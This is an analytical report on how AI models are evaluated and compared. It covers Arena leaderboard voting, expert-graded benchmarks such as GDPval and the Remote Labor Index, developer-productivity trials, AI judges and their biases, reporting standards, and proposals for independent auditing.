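The defences aim to make false votes harder to cast and easier to notice. A site can require visitors to log in, limit how often they vote, block automated visitors and look for people whose votes differ sharply from everyone else's. By late 2025, about half of Arena's users were logged in, according to Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, which summarises an interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. Arena also discards conversations in which a visitor asks about the model's identity, but this cannot stop a voter who recognises a model from its ordinary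 answers. Strict rules may also drive away honest visitors or lead a site to discard unusual but sincere opinions.

### Who votes, and on what

By Arena's count, the site had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes by June 2026. (Constantin's figure of 10 million votes may actually be the number of users.) Even a group this large can be unrepresentative of the public. Latent Space reports that 25% of users develop software for a living.

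The mix of voters can change which model ranks higher. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers B 55% of the time. If programmers cast 25% of the votes, A wins 53.75% of them overall and leads by 26 rating points, even though the other 75% of voters tend to prefer B. If programmers cast only 10% of the votes, B leads by 10 points. Both rankings are correct, but for different mixes of voters.

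The prompts are not a representative sample of people's needs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, which ruled out tasks such as summarising a long contract.

The mix of languages has also changed a lot. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site added a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025. A model that is especially good at Chinese could have risen and then fallen in the ratings over those months without changing at all. A rating from one period is therefore an imperfect guide to how the same model would compare with others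 in another period.

One remedy is to publish separate rankings for different groups of people as well as for different tasks. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard from the data-labelling company Scale AI that ranks models separately by voters' region, profession and age. Its voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid, but they get free access to leading models, so they are still people who want to use such models. Rankings for small groups are also imprecise. If a group casts 1% of the votes, the margins of error on its ratings are about ten times as wide as those on the overall ratings.

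### Selling evaluations to the companies on the board

Arena earns money from some of the companies whose models it ranks. When LMArena became a company in April 2025, it had not fully worked out a business model. That September it launched a paid service for businesses, AI laboratories and developers. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* describes the service as detailed evaluations based on visitors' feedback. Customers also receive samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times.

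Arena announced in *$100M in eight months*, published in June 2026, that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million (about $8.3 million a month), up from $30 million around the start of the year. Constantin notes that customers pay according to use, so the revenue is not guaranteed to recur, and a large laboratory could cut its spending at any time.

In January 2026, Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). In October, it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

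These payments give Arena a reason to keep its largest customers happy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared five months before the paid service began, so it is not evidence that Arena has favoured them in return for fees. Paying customers could also benefit without favouritism, because a laboratory that buys a detailed analysis of what voters like and dislike about its model can use it to raise its next model's rating. A university group that cannot afford the service would not have this help, although LMArena promises flexible pricing for non-profit institutions and open-weight models.

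Arena's stated safeguards are meant mainly to prevent direct influence on the rankings. LMArena promised to evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and Latent Space reports that developers cannot pay to have a model added to the leaderboard or removed from it. Arena's policy is not to stop testing a public model once it has started, and to publish the result. At least one of the two models in every comparison must be public, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models.

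Arena has also published the code that calculates its ratings, and it keeps a log of changes to the method. But it releases only a fraction of the votes, and it shares the results of private tests only with the developer whose model was tested. Outsiders can therefore check the calculation only on the released votes, and they cannot see how many variants a paying customer tested before choosing one to publish.

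## Expert graders, user trials and AI judges

Arena's visitors choose their own prompts and often vote on answers they cannot check. An evaluator who wants more control can set the tasks, recruit graders who know the subject and give them time to grade carefully. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at OpenAI, takes this approach to office work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy.

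Professionals with at least four years in an occupation wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. For these, it asked other professionals in the same occupation to rank unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and the rest by models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

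Claude Opus 4.1 did best in October 2025, with 47.6% of its work judged as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5 scored about 39%. Because ties count in the model's favour, a score of 50% is slightly short of parity. A model evenly matched with the professionals would score 55% if graders declared a tie 10% of the time.

The graders liked Claude's work mainly for its layout and GPT-5's for its accuracy, a difference that a single preference score does not show. They may also have guessed which model they were looking at, since OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok sometimes gave its own name. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work usable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29% of the sample bad or catastrophic, and thought GPT-5 should have won in 23% of cases.

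### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. The team collected 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. Three trained graders compare an AI agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's files as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the agent's work is accepted.

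The best of the six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, automated two. A difference of four projects is too small to support a ranking, so the researchers also had graders compare agents with each other, including on projects that both had failed. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons, progress that the automation rate was too coarse to show.

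GPT-5 scored about 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index in the same month. The index's freelance projects were longer and relied more on video, drawing and 3D design, where the agents were weak. GDPval's requests also spelled out what the professional wanted, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened them and left it to work out the context. Neither score measures how much human work AI can do in general.

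By November 2026, scores on the Remote Labor Index were far higher. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) lists 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of Fable's score is about 3 points, so chance cannot explain its lead or the rise from 2.5%. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain them, because 230 of the projects are private. The comparison over time assumes that graders applied the same standard in both years. The index also excludes work that requires talking to a client or working in a team.

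### How much of the graders' agreement is chance

Two GDPval graders who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, graders agreed 94.4% of the time about whether to accept a project. The second figure looks much better, but, as with Arena's voters, part of any agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

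Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If one grader accepts a share a of the projects and the other a share b, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Here are two invented sets of 100 projects:

| | Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few projects pass | 2 | 3 + 3 | 92 | 94% | 90.5% | 0.37 |
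| Nearly half pass | 42 | 3 + 3 | 52 | 94% | 50.5% | 0.88 |

In the first set, each grader accepts five projects, but only two of those are the same. The Remote Labor Index had a similar problem in 2025. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95.1% of the time, slightly more than the 94.4% for the real graders. The real graders clearly agreed that nearly all the work failed, but their agreement rate is no evidence that they agreed on which few projects should pass. The researchers rechecked every success, which guards against mistaken passes raising the low scores.

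At an automation rate of 41%, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.88. But Mazeika and colleagues expect raw agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

GDPval scores a loss for the model as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and calculates agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa is less directly applicable to such scores, although a weighted version exists for ordered verdicts. If both graders give losses, ties and wins in the same proportions, their expected agreement by chance is at least 50%. An agreement of 71% therefore corresponds to a weighted kappa of at most 0.42.

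Disagreement among graders makes models look more alike than they are. If each grader picks the better piece of work with probability r, and graders make mistakes independently, two graders agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Agreement of 71% therefore implies that r is about 82%. If model A's work is better than model B's on 60% of tasks, graders will prefer A's work on about 56% of them (0.82 × 60% + 0.18 × 40%). A still comes out ahead on average, but confirming its lead takes about 2.4 times as many tasks as it would with perfect graders. Taking the majority verdict of three graders raises accuracy from 82% to about 91%.

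Adding graders does not help if they all make the same mistake. A panel that gives too much credit for attractive slides may agree almost perfectly and still rank the wrong model first.

### Panels that match a population

An evaluator may care more about the public's opinion than an expert's when judging tone or helpfulness in everyday conversation. A planned sample gives better evidence of public opinion than votes from whoever happens to visit a voting site. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, ran the HUMAINE study, in which more than 20,000 people in the US and UK talked to pairs of models and compared them. Prolific recruited these participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

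Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. Age divided the participants more than the other characteristics, and some models ranked quite differently among younger and older people. Participants declared a tie about 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only about 10% of the time when judging which model was better overall. A short, ordinary conversation probably gives people little reason to trust one model more than another.

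If a sample still doesn't match the population, the evaluator can weight the groups:

weighted win rate = sum over groups of (share of the population × win rate in the group)

Suppose 600 younger people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and 400 older people prefer it 40% of the time. A wins 52% of the raw votes. If younger people make up only 40% of the population, A's weighted win rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%, so B ranks first. Weighting can correct only for characteristics the evaluator has recorded, and people who join paid online panels may differ from the rest of the population in other ways. A representative sample is also no better than the population at spotting false statements.

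### Trials of people working with and without AI

Comparing finished work does not show whether a person would get more done with the model's help. GDPval's figures give an idea of how far apart the two can be. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But an expert needed about 109 minutes to review a piece of work. If the expert redoes the task whenever GPT-5's version loses, the expected time is

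4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. By the same calculation, an expert using GPT-4o, which won far less often, would take longer than without AI.

An uplift study observes AI's effect on people's performance instead of calculating it. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions), describes such studies as measuring whether AI improves a person's ability to do a task relative to a "status quo" such as internet search. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If people could choose when to use AI, they might use it on their easiest tasks, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

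METR, which also measures time horizons, ran a trial of this kind in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

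| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the programmers believed it had taken about 80. They recorded their own hours for each task, so the gap is between the times they logged and their impression of how much the AI had helped. The 95% interval for the measured change in completion time runs from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown is statistically significant but its size is very uncertain.

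Earlier studies had found gains of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. Others had counted lines of code or completed changes, which can go up without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks before the coin toss. They don't claim that AI slows programmers down in general. Their participants knew unusually large, strict projects very well, so an AI had less to add, and the tools are now long out of date.

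Trials like this are also an expensive way to compare two models. The programmers earned $150 an hour, which comes to about $74,000 for 246 tasks averaging two hours each. The interval extended about 18 points either side of the result. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take nearly 14 times as many tasks and cost about $1 million in pay alone. Two leading models might well differ by less than 5 points.

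METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. METR estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for programmers returning from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks that AI probably did speed up such programmers by late 2025 and that the trial may have missed much of the effect.

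The trial broke down because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that people have since quoted the 18% as an established gain, although METR considers the data unreliable. Some of the same reluctance to work without AI had already appeared in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without it.

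Such choices can hide a large benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer keeps the first five out of the trial, the measured saving is zero, even if the researchers randomise the others properly.

METR has also turned to other kinds of evidence, including a survey that asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of what they produced (METR, 2026). METR describes surveys as a flawed but useful complement, because they are cheap but people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. In the first trial, participants' estimates were off by 39 percentage points and in the wrong direction. Records of ordinary use are plentiful and cover many kinds of work, but the people in them choose when to use AI.

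Official guidance on uplift studies is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces an initial public draft, SP 2400-801, which NIST published on 24 November 2026 with comments due by 22 February 2027. ("SI" appears to stand for "super intelligence", which NIST's website now lists as a topic.) The METR trials suggest that one hard problem for any such guidance is how to find a comparison group once people refuse to work without the technology.

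### Language models as judges

To use an AI judge, an evaluator gives a language model the task, one or two answers, the marking criteria and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. The model returns a score or a preference, often with an explanation. Changing the criteria only requires changing the prompt, so the same model can judge both poems and tax advice, though it may not judge both well.

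The use of AI judges spread after a 2023 study introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Those figures leave out ties, which removes many of the closest cases. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%.

The same study found several biases in the AI judges. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only about two thirds of the time. When they padded answers without adding information, Claude and GPT-3.5 chose the longer version more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 rarely did. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to rate their own answers more highly, but there was too little data to be sure.

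Evaluators can handle position bias by asking the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. They can correct for answer length statistically, much as Arena does with votes. To reduce favouritism, they can use judges from several developers and take the majority verdict, although models trained on similar data may share a bias.

AI judges can make worse errors. In JudgeBench, a test from 2024, a judge must choose between two answers, only one of which is objectively correct. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. In another experiment, researchers gave the same reply to every question, regardless of what was asked, and it won a high share of comparisons on automatic benchmarks. Those judges are several generations old, and current models probably make fewer such errors.

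The performance of newer judges seems to depend on what they have to decide. In the cybersecurity audit, two judges only had to match replies to an answer key, and they nearly always agreed. Deciding whether a software task is fair takes more judgement, and OpenAI's automated review of SWE-bench Pro found fewer broken tasks than its engineers did.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The relative gap is wider after correcting for chance. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.31 for the grader and 0.42 between experts. The grader did worst on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which is consistent with a bias towards its own model family. It did best on weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. A judge of this kind is therefore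 least reliable for comparing the leading models, where evaluators most need precision. OpenAI still recommends human experts, and marks 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the grader, some because they need internet access.

### Correcting a judge with human grades

The *Best Practice* guide tells evaluators to check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. They can also use that sample to correct the score:

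corrected score = judge's average on all answers + (human average − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge accepts 62% of a model's 5,000 answers. Experts grade a random 200 of them and accept 55%, while the judge accepts 60% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is about 5 points too high, so the corrected score is 57%.

The correction has a margin of error that depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If they disagree on 15% of the sample, the corrected score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 expert grades alone. The judge's 5,000 verdicts therefore add about as much precision as 115 more expert grades would. A judge that disagreed with the experts more often would add less, and a poor enough one would make the estimate less precise than the expert grades alone.

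To compare models, the evaluator needs a human-graded sample of each model's answers. If a judge is 5 points too generous to model A and accurate about model B, subtracting the average error of 2.5 points from both scores leaves A's lead 5 points too large. The evaluator also has to repeat the check against human grades when the judge changes. If a provider updates the judge without notice, every score on a leaderboard can change even if the ranked models have not.

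### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Human time | Repeatability | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison, as in GDPval | Nearly 2 hours for a grader's first look at a task | Moderate, since experts often disagree | Whose finished work professionals prefer |
| Acceptance test, as in the Remote Labor Index | About 34 minutes for three verdicts | Good if graders keep the same standard | Whether a client would accept the work |
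| Representative panel | One conversation per vote, with thousands of people | Good with the same sampling plan | What a population prefers |
| Randomised user trial | About 2 hours per task in METR's first trial, over several months | Poor, because tools and habits change | Whether AI helps people do the work |
| AI judge | Only the human-graded sample | High with a fixed model and prompt | Roughly what the human graders would have decided |

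An AI judge is by far the fastest and cheapest of these methods, and suits screening many models before experts examine a few. The *Best Practice* guide warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score. The Remote Labor Index tried detailed marking schemes but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so it asked people for an overall verdict instead.

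### Judging work beyond the grader's skill

Graders on the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11.4 minutes judging each submission, for projects that had taken an average of 28.9 hours. That was enough in 2025, when agents submitted corrupted files, eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, and houses that changed shape between drawings. Noticing that an attractive building has a staircase too narrow for fire regulations takes more time and expertise. As obvious faults disappear, a larger share of the remaining ones will be hard to spot, and some of the work behind the 41.3% may contain faults that nobody noticed.

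Graders can also reject work that is better than their own, as TheoPhysEval's specialists at first did with several of GPT-6 Astra's answers. More graders with the same knowledge would not have helped. If 10% of a model's work has a flaw that no grader can see, a panel of 300 will approve that 10% as readily as a panel of three.

Using more specialised graders and giving them more time helps up to a point. A second model can also point out a suspected error for a person to check, because confirming a mistake is usually easier than finding it. This works for a calculation, which has steps to check, but much less well for a business strategy or a research plan. A grader may have to wait to see how the plan turns out, and by then the model that wrote it will probably be obsolete.

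## What evaluation reform would require

Better graders extend testing to work that has no answer key, but they don't make two published scores comparable. To make scores comparable, evaluators would have to follow similar procedures and record how they produced each score. Readers would also need some reason to trust a score that a company publishes for its own product. There are proposals for all three, and those for record-keeping have progressed the most, while those that would end developers' control of the tests have progressed the least.

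### A common record for scores

Evaluators publish their results in papers, blog posts, leaderboards and log files, and each source leaves out different details. *Every Eval Ever*, which Batzner and colleagues released in June 2026, is both a public collection of results and a schema, a fixed list of fields with rules for what each may contain. About 150 researchers gave feedback on its design. Each record describes one run of one evaluation, in five blocks:

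- The source block gives the evaluator, who may be the developer, an independent party or the person contributing the record. It also shows whether the result comes from an actual run or from a paper or leaderboard.
- The model block gives the model's name in a standard form and the route to it, either a company's online service or software on the evaluator's own machines.
- The configuration block holds settings such as the randomness of the output and the number of samples.
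- The results block gives each score with its range, its uncertainty and whether higher or lower is better.
- An optional block holds the prompt, reply, correct answer and mark for every item, and an agent's tool calls.

The results block matters because one name can cover several measures. Researchers who compress models often report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total loss on the text and N is the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words, so figures from the two methods can't be meaningfully compared with each other. On the same text, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and the older OPT 6.7B has 10.86 and 12.29. Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's when measured per token but only 28% lower when measured per word.

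By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources in 31 formats. Converters translate the logs of three common harnesses, and a program checks each new record against the schema. Nobody can alter a record once the project has accepted it, so a correction appears as a separate entry. The collection includes both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, each listed with the harness used to produce it.

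Sources report the details much less often. The table shows how often they fill in some of the fields, with each of the 31 formats weighted equally.

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Name of the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that served the model | 27% |
| Randomness setting | 23% |
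| Maximum length of a reply | 23% |

The largest sources are among the worst, which is why only 2% of all results name the platform.

Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records. If they had required every record to name the platform, they would have kept about 4,000 of more than 200,000 results. But a score with no known set-up sits in the same database as a fully documented one, and someone who sorts by score will compare them. The schema shows which details are missing, so a careful user can filter out incomplete records. It also gives each run its own identifier instead of trying to decide which runs are the same, so users have to find duplicates themselves.

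The project depends on volunteers, and its schema only partly supports human votes, images and groups of agents. The project also cannot recover details that nobody recorded. Developers control most of the missing details about commercial models, so the records for those models will stay incomplete unless they take part.

A report that makes a single score comparable can be short. The example below is for an invented model and benchmark, and includes the reason for each entry.

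| What to report | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, version and items | RepairBench 2.1, all 500 tasks | OpenAI ran 477 tasks of SWE-bench Verified while Anthropic ran 500 |
| Model and route | Model A, version of 3 November, through its developer's interface | Open models' scores on GPQA Diamond varied with the host |
| Evaluator | Outside laboratory, with the developer paying | Developers gain from high scores |
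| Prompt and scaffold | Published template, mini-swe-agent with its version number | Opus 4.5 scored 42% and 78% on CORE-Bench in two scaffolds |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, at most 1 million tokens per task, no web access | Agents can find answers online |
| Attempts | Average of 5 single attempts | A majority vote over 64 answers is a different measure |
| Scoring rule | The projects' own tests, with failed requests counted as wrong | Gemma-4 scored 100% on one test when unreadable replies did not count |
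| Result | 72.4%, standard error 1.9 points | A lead of a point or two may be chance |
| Marks for each item | A file of 2,500 ones and zeros | Paired comparisons need them |

Evaluators most often leave out the last entry, though it is among the easiest to add. Even the owner of a secret test could publish the mark for each question under a code number, which would allow paired comparisons without revealing the questions. A report like this lets readers check whether its score is comparable with another.

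### Uniform grading, flexible prompting

Good records show how procedures differ, and official guidance is meant to reduce those differences. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on tests that a program or an AI judge can mark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI. NIST asked commenters which practices were already established and which were only emerging, a sign of how unsettled the field is. The comment period ended on 31 March, but NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December.

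The centre behind the draft, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since changed its name. In September, President Trump ordered that the term "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). That probably explains the new name, which appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

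In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its *Best Practice* guide, which builds on NIST's draft. Members discussed the work at a meeting in Seoul (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build.

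The most useful idea in the guidance is a distinction between grading answers and producing them. Grading should always be uniform, with the same criteria and the same graders for every model, because otherwise the scores partly reflect differences between graders. Whether prompts and settings should be uniform depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose an evaluator tries two models with a common prompt and then looks for the best prompt for each:

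| | Common prompt | Best prompt found |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 71% |
| Model B | 62% | 75% |

A company that must use the common prompt should choose A. A government that wants to know whether either model can do something dangerous needs the 75% score, since a determined user would also search for a better prompt. Both columns are legitimate, but a chart comparing A's 70% with B's 75% would be misleading because it mixes the two. There is no similar justification for using a lenient grader for one model and a strict one for the other.

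The search for a better prompt is part of elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. It can inflate scores in the same way as private testing on Arena. If an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, and chance moves each score by about 3 points, the best of the 20 will look about 5.6 points too good on average. The network therefore tells evaluators to split the items into separate sets and calls the failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests:

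1. an exploratory set of two to five items, for trying things out by hand
2. a tuning set with 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
3. an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished

Splitting a small benchmark this way makes its scores less precise. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and at a score of 77%, testing on only those questions would double the standard error from 3 to 6 points. The network notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more. An evaluator can also tune on similar questions from elsewhere, such as the 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set.

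The rest of the guidance is mostly good laboratory practice. Evaluators should start with small runs, read transcripts, and keep complete logs of the tested model and any AI judge, along with the exact version of the code. They should record which settings they tried and discarded, and whether the model's safeguards were on. The network's glossary also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators decide on their experiments and draft their report before they get access to the model. This would stop them from choosing the most flattering measure after seeing the results.

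One recommendation could make evaluators less independent of developers. To catch a faulty connection to a model, evaluators should check that results on the exploratory set roughly match the developer's published scores, and investigate large differences. With only five items in the set, this check can detect little except a complete failure. A model that is right 70% of the time would, by chance, get two or fewer right in about one check in six. And if evaluators look for bugs only when their score is lower than the developer's, they will correct errors that lower the model's score and miss those that raise it. Evaluators could avoid this by looking just as hard for mistakes when the two scores agree.

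The guidance leaves out much of what is now hardest to compare. It does not cover problems specific to agents, including scaffold design, or the interpretation of results. It also leaves open which of its many steps to prioritise when money is short, as it is for most third-party evaluators.

### Checklists for people who write tests

Careful procedure cannot fix a badly made benchmark, so other researchers have written standards for test makers. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) list 46 good practices for benchmarks, from design to retirement. They assessed 24 benchmarks and found large differences in quality. Most did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most made their results hard to repeat.

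Agent tests need additional checks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around two conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the scoring rule should pass an agent only if it solved the task. The airline part of tau-bench broke the second condition. Some customers make requests that the agent should refuse, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing also left the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the tasks. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

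Every maker of an agent benchmark could test it before release by running an agent that does nothing, which takes minutes. Other faults are harder to catch with a checklist. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, which would satisfy most checklists, but many of its tasks were still faulty. Benchmark makers therefore also need a way to receive complaints and publish corrected versions after release, when users and strong models start to expose the mistakes.

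### Taking the test away from the developer

Developers could follow all this advice and still choose which results to publish. A proposal from May 2026 would have outside auditors run every benchmark that a developer reports at a model's launch. The developer would give the auditor access to a nearly final model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The auditor would commit in advance to publishing the results on launch day. If the developer wanted to use its own scaffold, the auditor would test the model with both that scaffold and a standard one, and report both scores.

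The auditors would ideally be non-profit organisations, perhaps with separate ones for coding, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Companies, governments and donors would all fund them, so that no auditor depended on a single funder, and the companies would have no seats on the auditors' boards. Developers could also give auditors their private benchmarks to run on rival models without publishing the questions. Until such auditors exist, the developers could agree on a common method for public benchmarks and release a joint report on their current and older models.

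Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, is a precedent from another industry. A Volvo earned the top rating five months after carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to do so. Participation is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has revised its tests repeatedly and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

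American companies once reported their accounts largely as they liked. The United States developed common accounting rules after the Great Depression and created a public board to oversee auditors after the scandals around 2001.

Both comparisons support the general idea but also show its weakness. A crash tester can buy a car from a dealer and know that customers get the same one. An AI auditor would receive a model before release, through an interface that the developer controls, and would need a way to check that the public version is identical. Llama 4 Maverick's two versions on Arena show why this check matters. Repeating part of the test after launch, from an ordinary customer account, would catch large differences.

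The history of financial auditing is less encouraging about voluntary schemes. Arthur Andersen was formally independent of the energy company Enron, but Enron paid it for both auditing and consulting, and the firm approved accounts that hid huge debts. The law that followed in 2002 created the oversight board and limited the other services auditors may sell to their clients. Mixed funding would help AI auditors, but an auditor that receives most of its money from four large developers could still be reluctant to offend any of them.

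The proposal also lets developers choose the tests, so each could pick the ones that suit its model. Requiring every developer to report a fixed core set would prevent this. A week is enough for automatic tests but very short for human grading. Grading one model on GDPval's public tasks the way OpenAI did would take about 2,000 hours, so finishing in a week would require 50 professionals working full time.

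### The access that evaluators have now

Outside evaluators have recently gained more access to the leading developers, though for a different purpose. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

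In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are far better than letting a developer decide whether to disclose a bad result, but they can still make models hard to compare. If a company removed the computing budget from a report for commercial reasons, readers could not tell whether its model had beaten a rival's or had just been allowed more attempts. Evaluators could reduce this problem by marking every redaction and agreeing beforehand on details that a company may never remove, such as those in the table above. Launch scores get most of their attention in the first few days, so a report delayed by a month will change few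 minds.

Embedded evaluators also answer different questions than benchmark auditors do. They can examine internal systems and read a company's private records, which may reveal risks that no public test would detect, but this work doesn't produce scores for comparing models from different companies. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI and could in principle run the same test at each, but both companies granted that access voluntarily and could decline to renew it.

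### What governments ask for

The European Union has the most detailed official requirements. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk".

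The network's guidance notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the model did rather than a fault in the test. GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark would not meet this requirement, because it came from failed requests. A result is externally valid if it also holds in real conditions, and reproducible if someone else can obtain it again.

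Under the Code, developers should also draw out a model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, and bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter because few organisations can test for risks such as biological weapons.

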